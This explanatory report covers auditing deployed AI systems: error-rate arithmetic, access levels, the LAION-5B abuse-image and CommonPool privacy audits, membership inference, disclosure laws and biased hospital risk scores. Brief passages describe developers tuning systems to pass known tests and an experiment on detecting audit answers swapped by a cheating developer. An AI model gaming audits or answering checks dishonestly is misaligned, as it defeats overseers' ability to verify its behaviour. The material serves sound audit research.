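# Auditing deployed AI systems: training data, performance and the reasons for outputs

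## What an audit of a deployed AI system asks and what access it needs

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination against stated criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard, a purchase contract or the maker's own claims. Auditing is old in finance and food safety but new in AI, where its effects have been uneven. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022 and reported that consequences such as a recall, a redesign or a ban were fairly uncommon.

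Auditors examine a deployed system, which is a model in real use together with its threshold, its users and the procedures around it. The model produces a score. The threshold is the score above which the system flags, matches or recommends someone, and people then act on the result or ignore it. Two banks could therefore buy the same model and treat their customers quite differently.

The auditor of an AI system can be its maker, a hired firm, or an outsider such as a journalist, an academic or a regulator. Researchers label these arrangements inconsistently. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired firm an "external" auditor, while Birhane and colleagues call it "internal" because it has a contract with the company it audits. Asking who pays and who can stop publication is more useful. Makers have the most access and the strongest reasons to withhold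 findings. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. A hired firm's contract may give the client control over what is published. Outsiders can publish freely but struggle to get data, and companies can pressure them to stop. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch ended an investigation of Instagram under corporate pressure, according to Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*.

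### Three questions about one loan system

A hypothetical bank screens loan applications with a model. The model uses an applicant's income, debts, payment history and time in the current job to score the risk of default within two years between 0 and 1. The system flags applications that score above 0.3, and a loan officer normally refuses them.

An auditor can ask where the training data came from. Suppose the bank bought the records from a car-loan company in another region, under a licence that covers only research. Suppose also that the label, the recorded answer the model learned to predict, was "two missed payments" rather than default. These are serious findings about data provenance, but they do not show how often the system is wrong about the bank's own customers. Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can yield models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness, depending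 on choices made later in training.

The auditor can instead ask how well the system performs, and might find that it wrongly flags 10% of reliable borrowers among both men and women. The licence would still cover only research, and a customer the bank refused would still not know why.

The auditor can also ask why the system produced a particular output. Examining the inside of the model might show that one applicant failed because she had held her job for only eight months, and that she would have passed with two years. That explanation could be faithful, meaning that it correctly identifies what produced the score, even if short employment is a poor predictor of default or half the employment dates in the training data are wrong.

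### Counting errors

Performance needs some arithmetic, and it needs the truth about each case. Lenders rarely have it, because an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay. So suppose that for one month the bank lends to all 1,000 applicants whatever their score, then waits two years. A confusion matrix sets what the system did against what happened:

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
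|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of people who should be flagged that the system does flag (80 of the 100 defaulters, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged that the system flags anyway (90 of the 900 who repaid, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly (80 of 170, or 47%), and the false discovery rate is the share who were flagged wrongly (90 of 170, or 53%).

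The same 90 people are therefore 10% of reliable borrowers and 53% of flagged applicants. Both figures are correct, but a vendor will tend to quote the lower one and a critic the higher one. Overall accuracy is even less informative here, because the system is right about 890 people in 1,000, while a system that flagged nobody would be right about 900.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted thing is true. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

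precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *s* stays at 80% and *f* at 10% but only 2% of 1,000 applicants default, the system flags 16 of 20 defaulters and 98 of 980 reliable borrowers, so precision falls to 16 in 114, or 14%. If 30% default, the same model flags 240 of 300 defaulters and 70 of 700 others, and precision rises to 77%. For the same reason, a system with identical sensitivity and false positive rates for two groups will have different precision for each if their base rates differ. This conflict between fairness measures comes up again in the Amsterdam welfare case.

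A model is calibrated if, among applicants with a score of about 0.3, about 30 in 100 default. Calibration is useful but easy to overrate. A model that gave every one of these 1,000 applicants a score of 0.1 would be calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Calibration also does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rates, and the developer answered that the scores were calibrated across groups.

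If the bank lowered its threshold from 0.3 to 0.2, it would catch more defaulters but also refuse more people who would have repaid. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scores give an area of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The area measures how well a model ranks people, regardless of the threshold. Zaccour and colleagues trained one model to predict reoffending by parolees and another to predict public health insurance coverage. The insurance model ranked people better, with an area of 0.81 against 0.73, but at its threshold it caught only 57% of the people it should have, against 83% for the parole model.

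### Why small groups are hard to audit

All these rates are estimates from a sample. If an auditor finds 10 wrong flags among 100 reliable borrowers, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 6% to 17%. With 100 wrong flags among 1,000 borrowers, it runs from about 8% to 12%. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of borrowers, so halving it takes about four times as many.

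A sample may contain too few people from a small group to measure the system's performance on that group precisely. If a minority makes up 5% of the bank's 1,000 applicants, it has 50 people in the sample and, at a 10% base rate, five defaulters. Catching one more or one fewer of those defaulters changes the system's sensitivity for the group by 20 percentage points.

If the sample is too small, an audit can even misidentify which group is disadvantaged. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of their parole model, whose predictions had a true gap of seven percentage points against Black parolees. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the opposite direction. Such reversals were very unlikely when the model was heavily biased, so the risk is greatest for moderate disparities.

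Recent active sampling methods reduce the number of cases an auditor needs by choosing which ones to submit. As in active learning, the auditor keeps track of every rule that fits the system's answers so far, then submits a case for which those rules predict different answers, since any other case would rule none of them out. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) applies this to pairs of people from different groups, to learn how the system treats one group relative to another without rebuilding the whole model. Each further decimal place of precision takes only a roughly fixed number of extra queries when the pattern of differences is simple, but the saving shrinks or disappears as the pattern gets more complicated. The method estimates statistical parity, which is whether the system flags or selects groups at equal rates. Measuring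 an error rate also requires the true outcome of each case, such as whether an applicant would have repaid a loan, and querying the system cannot reveal that.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Before using a model, a bank normally tests it on old applications kept out of training. The result measures the model's performance on one set of people at one time. If a recession triples the default rate, precision changes as in the calculation above, and sensitivity may change too, because people may default for reasons that are rare in the training data. Auditors call such a change drift, whether it occurs in the data a system receives or in the system itself.

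People also affect how a deployed system performs. Loan officers may refuse every flagged applicant without looking, or overrule the flags they dislike, and applicants may learn which answers get them approved. The system's decisions also affect its future training data, since a bank that refuses flagged applicants will later retrain only on the customers it accepted. Vadlamani and colleagues add that makers can tune a product to pass a known test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. They propose continuous monitoring, in which the auditor repeatedly estimates the risk that the live system has broken a stated limit on, say, unfairness. This is difficult because true outcomes arrive late or never. The invented bank will have to wait two years to learn this year's error rate, and will learn it only for the people who got a loan.

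### What each level of access can show

Access means what the auditor may see or run. The levels can be combined, and the table takes each one alone.

| Access | Data: where did it come from? | Performance: how well does it work? | Reasons: why this output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only: submit chosen cases, record the outputs | No, apart from fragments | Flagging rates by group; error rates if the auditor knows the true answers | In part: which changes to a case change the output |
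| Outcome records: past decisions and what followed | No | Yes, for the people and period on record | No, only correlations |
| Training data and documents | Yes | Only the maker's own test results | Design choices, though not the cause of a single output |
| The model itself: run it, inspect its inner workings, alter it | Little | Yes, given cases with known answers | The most, with methods that are still imperfect |

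Outcome records alone can provide evidence of discrimination. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud detection algorithm for childcare allowance using only confusion matrices for different groups. Zaccour and colleagues report that the analysis was used as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

Documents can reveal decisions that outsiders would struggle to infer. According to Cen and Alur, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" around 2017. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

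### The dispute over query access

Many outside auditors rely on querying the system or examining a sample of its past outputs. Specialists call this black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it is not enough. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they miss rare failures, and their results depend on which queries they think of. A developer who knows the test can change the system's answers to it without fixing the flaw. Explanations drawn from inputs and outputs alone often misidentify what caused a decision.

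Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals gives auditors a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot flatters users' political views. By querying it, the auditor can only collect examples of conversations in which it did or did not flatter them. If the auditor finds that nobody can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and training data so that they can trace a fault to its source.

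Cen and Alur are more moderate. They treat query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because it tests the model that people will encounter, whereas the same training data or code could produce many different models. They accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or practices, but think auditors often don't need full access to the development process. Cathy O'Neil, an auditor whose company works with query access, was blunter. In her mathbabe post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), she treats the paper by Casper and colleagues as academic commentary on work that mostly happens outside academia.

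An experiment from November 2026 suggests that the access an auditor needs depends on the audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, the number of queries they got and how much of the target model they could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

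The result reversed when the task was to detect a cheating developer, who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance (an area under the ROC curve of about 0.5), however many queries they had. Three further kinds of access, to the model's raw score and to two of its inner layers, each raised that area by between 0.05 and 0.08.

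These were tiny classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, so the exact figures will not apply to a bank's model, but the pattern still matters for the dispute. Queries may be enough to measure a disparity if the owner answers honestly, but queries that return only a yes or a no are a poor way to check whether the answers are honest.

### Why developers withhold access, and some ways around it

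Developers give three main reasons for refusing more access: personal data in the records, trade secrets, and the security of the model. The law supports some of these reasons. Cen and Alur note that the risk assessment rules in California's privacy act do not require a business to divulge trade secrets, and that European data protection law requires data processing, including audits, to be necessary and proportionate. Even queries carry some risk, because an outsider who makes enough of them can copy a model. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues therefore suggest that a cap on the number of queries might be appropriate, though a cap could prevent auditors from collecting the sample sizes discussed above.

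Commercial interest is hard to separate from these reasons. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, to protect trade secrets. Both companies had publicly said that evaluators should have editorial independence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to work inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the arrangement but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

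Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to satisfy both sides. One approach is to match access to what the auditor needs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) would let general auditors read policies and records, but would give technical evaluators access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) only in rooms with no outside network and no way to export data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes queries to the model, with generous limits, as the minimum access, and adds weights, internal activity and company records as the required level of assurance rises.

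A simpler way to protect personal data is to add random noise to each count in a confusion matrix, a technique known as differential privacy that hides any one person's contribution. Zaccour and colleagues found that with more than 5,000 people, the noisy tables gave reliable comparisons between groups even under strong privacy settings. With 1,000 people, the comparisons were reliable under a moderate setting. Privacy is therefore a weak reason for an agency to release nothing about its error rates, at least where the groups are large.

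Audits that involve trade secrets need more elaborate technical protection. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran a test inside a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. Each side first checks a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The developer then sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the test questions, and only summary results come out. In the pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private safety prompts that Google never saw, while the evaluators never saw the model. The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Google was both the model's owner and the cloud provider, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers not to collude with it. Summary results also cover only performance, not training data or the reasons for outputs. *Agentic Witnessing*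 (Rowstron, 2026) goes some way towards covering those by placing a language model in the enclave to inspect private data or code and answer a limited number of yes-or-no questions about it, but this requires trusting that model's judgement.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct, and anyone can check it without seeing the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that such proofs still require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Credit models are far smaller, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through an audit of a lender's risk model in which the proof confirms that the declared model computed a given score from approved data. The auditor must still check separately where the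 approved data came from and whether the property proved is the one the regulator requires.

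## The LAION-5B images behind Stable Diffusion

LAION-5B is an index of 5.85 billion images on the public web, each paired with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 so that researchers outside the large companies could train models that connect pictures with text. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that generates images from written descriptions, trained it on parts of the index. Because LAION had published the whole index, outsiders could check what was in it, which is rarely possible with a deployed system's training data.

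### How LAION built the index

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the address of each image that came with alt-text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. After downloading the images, they dropped those with alt-text under five characters or files under 5 kilobytes.

The main filter was CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and an accurate description of it. The team measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. They kept pairs with English text that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The process was cheap because it needed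 very little human checking, but CLIP's errors and biases affected which pairs were kept.

An image that matches its caption well can still be illegal or harmful. The team tried to filter out illegal images automatically. For other troubling content, such as pornography, they published a classifier's score for each image and let users decide what to exclude. They recommended the index for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation.

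LAION's index lists the web address, caption, image dimensions and automatic scores for each image-caption pair. Developers download the images from those addresses because LAION did not distribute them. Links stop working over time, so developers who use the same index in different years get different training data.

Stable Diffusion's makers were fairly open about which parts of LAION-5B they used. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, they trained the first version for 237,000 steps on the English part, then for 194,000 steps on 170 million high-resolution images. For the next version, they continued training on images that another program had rated as attractive and probably free of watermarks. In the card, they warned that the data contained adult material and that the model was not fit for product use without further safeguards. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025)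 point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that commercial image generators with millions of users were nonetheless trained on LAION-5B.

Google was more cautious about releasing its image generator, Imagen. Fortune (2023) reported that the company built Imagen on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to make the generator public, after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

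### What a provenance record must hold

An auditor needs the eight items in this table to trace a model's training data. LAION-5B's makers and users documented more of them than most dataset makers and users do, but left gaps.

| Item | What the makers or users recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Common Crawl, and a web address for each image | Who took the picture and who uploaded it |
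| Date | Web crawls up to September 2022 | When the crawler found each image |
| Selection | The CLIP thresholds and size limits | The roughly 44 billion rejected pairs |
| Labelling | Captions from the websites, scores from classifiers | Systematic human checks of either |
| Licence | Terms for the index | Terms for the images |
| Consent | No entry for individual images | Whether the people pictured and the site owners agreed |
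| Version | The original and two cleaned versions from 2024 | Which copy each developer holds, and which links were dead when they downloaded it |
| Models trained on it | The subsets behind Stable Diffusion | A full list of other models |

Licence and consent need separate entries because different people give them. A photographer can license a portrait for anyone to use without asking the person in it. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person in a photograph, the copyright owner, the uploader and the website's host. They also describe someone who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of LAION's developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

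### The Stanford audit

In late 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked the index for child sexual abuse material. He could not legally look for such images by eye, so he relied mainly on digital fingerprints (Thiel 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

Child-protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes computed from confirmed abuse images. A perceptual fingerprint stays similar when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture, whereas a cryptographic one changes completely with any change to the file. Thiel submitted image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares perceptual fingerprints with those of known images, and used classifiers to find possible abuse images that were not already known. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which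 has permission to view such material, then checked candidates where it could. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse images themselves.

The audit identified 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The confirmed images make up about 0.000017% of the index. A random sample of ten million entries would contain about two of them, so Thiel had to focus on the parts of the index where matches were most likely. Searching this way can prove that such images are present, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

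Thiel believed the true number was higher. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, though the images behind them may have been online when developers trained their models. His "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report's official publication date. In its statement that day, LAION (2023) stressed that it offered only links to public content and had developed its own filters. Thiel criticised those filters for relying on keywords and LAION's own classifier. He told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known image if it had worked with a child-protection organisation while building the index.

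Thousands of people had already copied the index, so if LAION had deleted only the offending links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images. LAION (2024) therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, mostly ones that its filters rated as suspicious. Because the illegal links are hidden among these, developers can safely use the difference between the versions to clean their own copies.

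LAION published the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It contains about 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions, one of which also leaves out most pornography. LAION had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford reported, by matching the dataset against lists of more than 16 million fingerprints and web addresses from child-protection organisations, and further fingerprints from Thiel. It called 2,236 an upper bound and said this refuted claims of many thousands, but the bound covers only images on those lists. It leaves out images that no one has reported and altered copies that exact fingerprints miss.

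LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the owner of a faulty system first, and with an earlier warning LAION would have taken the links offline sooner.

None of this changed models that developers had already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised the cleaned index but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn. The day before the re-release, Runway ML took down an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion and described the removal as a planned retirement.

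It is also uncertain how much the illegal images affected what the models can produce. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, acknowledged that a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. The report said the abuse images probably had some influence, but that their number does not show the influence was large. Measuring it would require training comparable models with and without those images.

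### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool is a successor to LAION-5B, with 12.8 billion pairs from the same web archive. Its makers released it in 2023 with software that blurs faces by default. Hong and colleagues audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or one in a thousand, for personal information. When they downloaded the images in April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked.

To count résumés, the researchers used software to read the text in each image and search for words such as "curriculum vitae", which produced 3,634 images. They looked through these and kept the 805 that were legible résumés or cover letters and not obvious fakes. They then searched for each person online and kept the 168 documents that shared at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year, with a public profile or news article.

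The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 documents suggest about 168,000 in all. The 95% confidence interval, widened because the team made several estimates at once, runs from 136,000 to 200,000. Even the upper figure probably undercounts the résumés, since the keyword search missed some and many real people have no public profile. Some documents included the birth dates of applicants' children or the contact details of referees, who may never have agreed to appear online.

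Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The team checked these by hand and threw out 357 drawings and 234 false alarms, which left 854 images of real people with unblurred faces. That is 0.85% of the sample, which implies between 100 and 119 million such images in the whole dataset, not counting any with faces that both detectors missed. Most of the 854 images showed small faces that were hard to identify, but some faces were clear, and 52 of the images came with a name.

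CommonPool's creators tested their face detector before release and found that it caught about 91% of faces, which still leaves a great many unblurred in a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

CommonPool's makers intended the dataset for academic research, but the licence they attached to its index allows commercial use and does not cover the images. The legal position also depends on where the people and companies are. European data protection law covers personal data even if they are public, while California's privacy act exempts much "publicly available" information.

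### Missing and wrong licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, examined 44 popular collections of text data for language models, which together contain 1,858 datasets (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. The team searched for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with what three popular websites displayed.

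| Website | No licence shown | Licence shown as too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The team traced each dataset back to its creators and cut the share without a known licence to about 31%. Most of the missing licences therefore existed, but people had lost them while copying and repackaging the data.

The right-hand column includes restricted datasets for which a website showed no licence at all. The team's counts separate these from datasets wrongly listed as open to commercial use. Of the 432 datasets that their creators had limited to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 (28%) as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217 (50%). A company that trusted the site would have broken the creators' terms without knowing it. The team thinks this usually happens because someone mistakes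 the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

The counts also depend on a legal judgement. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models, and Mahari and colleagues treated that restriction as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that the terms may not bind people who did not generate the outputs themselves, in which case some of the labels counted as wrong are defensible.

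The initiative later extended its work to nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets. It found that developers of models that handle several types of media now rely overwhelmingly on web crawls, synthetic data and social media platforms such as YouTube. Ownership and consent are often hard to trace in such material.

### When the training data are secret

All these audits depended on open data. Thiel told Hendrix that he expected other image generators to have the same problem to varying degrees, and OpenAI told Fortune that it did not use LAION. Nobody outside the companies could check either claim.

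Membership inference is an attempt to find out from the model itself. The auditor picks a text and asks whether the model's developer trained on it. The method relies on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it).

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss is a hint that the model has seen the text before. But a nursery rhyme or a standard contract clause is easy to predict anyway. To correct for that, the auditor does the following:

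1. Compute the loss of the model under audit on the text, say 2.1.
2. Compute the loss of a reference model that never trained on the text, say 2.6. The difference is 0.5.
3. Compute the same difference for many similar texts that the model under audit certainly did not train on.
4. If only 1% of those texts show a difference of 0.5 or more, treat the text as a likely part of the training data, with a false positive rate of about 1%.

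The strongest version compares the audited model with many reference models, half trained with the text and half without it, to see which half it resembles more. This is expensive and requires the audited model's probabilities for each token, which many commercial products do not provide.

The third step is where many studies went wrong. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, built a popular test from old Wikipedia pages, which were probably in the models' training data, and pages about events from 2023, which could not have been. The two groups differ in much more than whether the models trained on them, so a program can often separate them by looking for recent dates, without using any model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat the best reported results on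 several published test sets with simple programs of this kind. The earlier results therefore don't show that the methods had detected training data.

A fair test splits one collection of texts at random and trains the model on only one part. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that most attacks barely beat guessing on such test sets. One reason is that developers train models on enormous datasets and typically show them each text only once or a few times, so a single text leaves little trace.

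The methods tested there needed fairly little computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied the computationally intensive version to models with up to a billion parameters. It worked better than chance, but in realistic settings the area under the ROC curve stayed below 0.7. When the team retrained a model with different random choices, the verdict on an individual text could also flip. For many texts it was no better than a coin toss, which is too weak to support an accusation against a developer.

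Getting a model to reproduce a long text is much better evidence, because no model could do that by chance. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 about 70%. Image models can memorise too. In its Stable Diffusion model card, CompVis acknowledges some memorisation of pictures that appear repeatedly in the training data.

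Extraction shows that the text was in the training data, but not how the developer got it, whether by buying the book, downloading a pirated copy or collecting it piecemeal from websites. A failed extraction proves very little, because models do not memorise most of what they train on and companies train them to refuse such requests.

### Matching outputs to open data

If the training data are open, an auditor can search them directly. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo language models, whose training data are public (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). It finds the longest word sequences in a model's answer that also appear verbatim in the training data. It then keeps the most distinctive ones, made up of rarer words, and displays the documents that contain them. An index prepared in advance lets the tool search trillions of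 tokens in seconds.

OLMoTrace can show whether a sentence is in the training data and where, which is difficult to establish by membership inference. A match doesn't show that the document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Suppose an OLMo model states that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence on a discussion forum. The model may have learned the claim from a hundred medical pages that put it differently, and might have written the same sentence without the forum page. The only direct test is to retrain the model without that page and see whether the answer changes, which would be far too expensive to do for every answer. Finding no match is also inconclusive, since a model can paraphrase or translate what it has learned.

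### What developers must now disclose

Two laws now require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

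In the template, providers name large public datasets, describe their other data sources, give the period of web crawling, and list the steps they took to respect copyright and remove illegal content. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. Providers need not list individual pages, and can give the total amount of data in very broad ranges, such as a billion to 10 trillion tokens for text.

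California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a summary of their training data that includes the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and collection dates, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it.

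Such summaries are useful mostly when the data are already open. Hugging Face has published an EU summary for SmolLM3, a small language model whose training datasets are largely public, so an auditor can go from the summary to the data. The large commercial developers have usually described their data in terms too general for an auditor to draw a sample from. OpenAI's system cards, for example, mention information from the public internet, from partners, and from users and human trainers.

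Even a complete form would not allow an outsider to repeat most of the audits described above. Thiel needed the address or fingerprint of each image, and Hong and colleagues needed a random sample of the data. Neither law requires developers to release these. The licence audit is the most feasible, because the EU template requires the names of large public datasets, and an auditor could look up their original terms. The auditor still could not check smaller datasets or private deals. Both laws also leave out most systems used to make decisions about individuals, such as credit scores or hospital risk models, unless a general-purpose or generative model is involved.

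Checking for abuse images, at least, would not require developers to publish anything. A child-protection organisation could run its fingerprint list against a company's training data inside a secure enclave and release only the number of matches. The company would still have to show that the data in the enclave were the data it had used for training.

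## Two US hospital risk scores tested on patients' records

Researchers have tested two widely used risk scores against US hospitals' detailed records of what happened to their patients. One score selects patients for extra care. The other warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Much of the trouble with both scores came from their labels, the outcomes they were trained to predict.

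### Comparing patients with equal scores

US health systems run "care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so places are limited, and health systems use software to help decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a leading commercial product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year.

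The researchers used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider them if they scored above the 55th. The researchers had the score's inputs, its outputs, the definition of its label, and each patient's later health and costs, which is far more than most outside auditors get. They had no contact with the score's maker until they finished.

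The score drew on a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, and left out race. To test it, Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. If *R* is the score, *H* is a measure of health and E stands for the average, an unbiased score satisfies

E(*H* | *R*, Black) = E(*H* | *R*, white).

This is a form of calibration against health, the outcome the hospital cares about. The team measured health mainly by counting each patient's active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 such illnesses and white patients 3.8.

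Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer illnesses on record, so a count of diagnoses would understate the gap if Black patients had less access to care. The team therefore also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

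The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. When the researchers repeated their comparison using costs instead of health, the gap almost disappeared, so an auditor who checked the score only against its label would have passed it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

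Both results can hold because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination within it.

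Two patients with the same five illnesses can have different healthcare costs. One might see several specialists and cost $12,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work and costs $9,000. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the first patient higher, and more data or a better algorithm would only reinforce that ranking. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

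Cost was still a defensible proxy. Insurers record it for everyone, sicker people cost more on average, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on some other care, such as primary care visits. A label closer to that purpose would be the number of illnesses, or the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays alone.

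### What a different label would change

The study's best-known figure is an estimate of how many Black patients the score kept out. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. In a simulation, the researchers compared white patients just above this cut-off with Black patients just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient whenever the white patient had fewer chronic illnesses. They repeated the swaps until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

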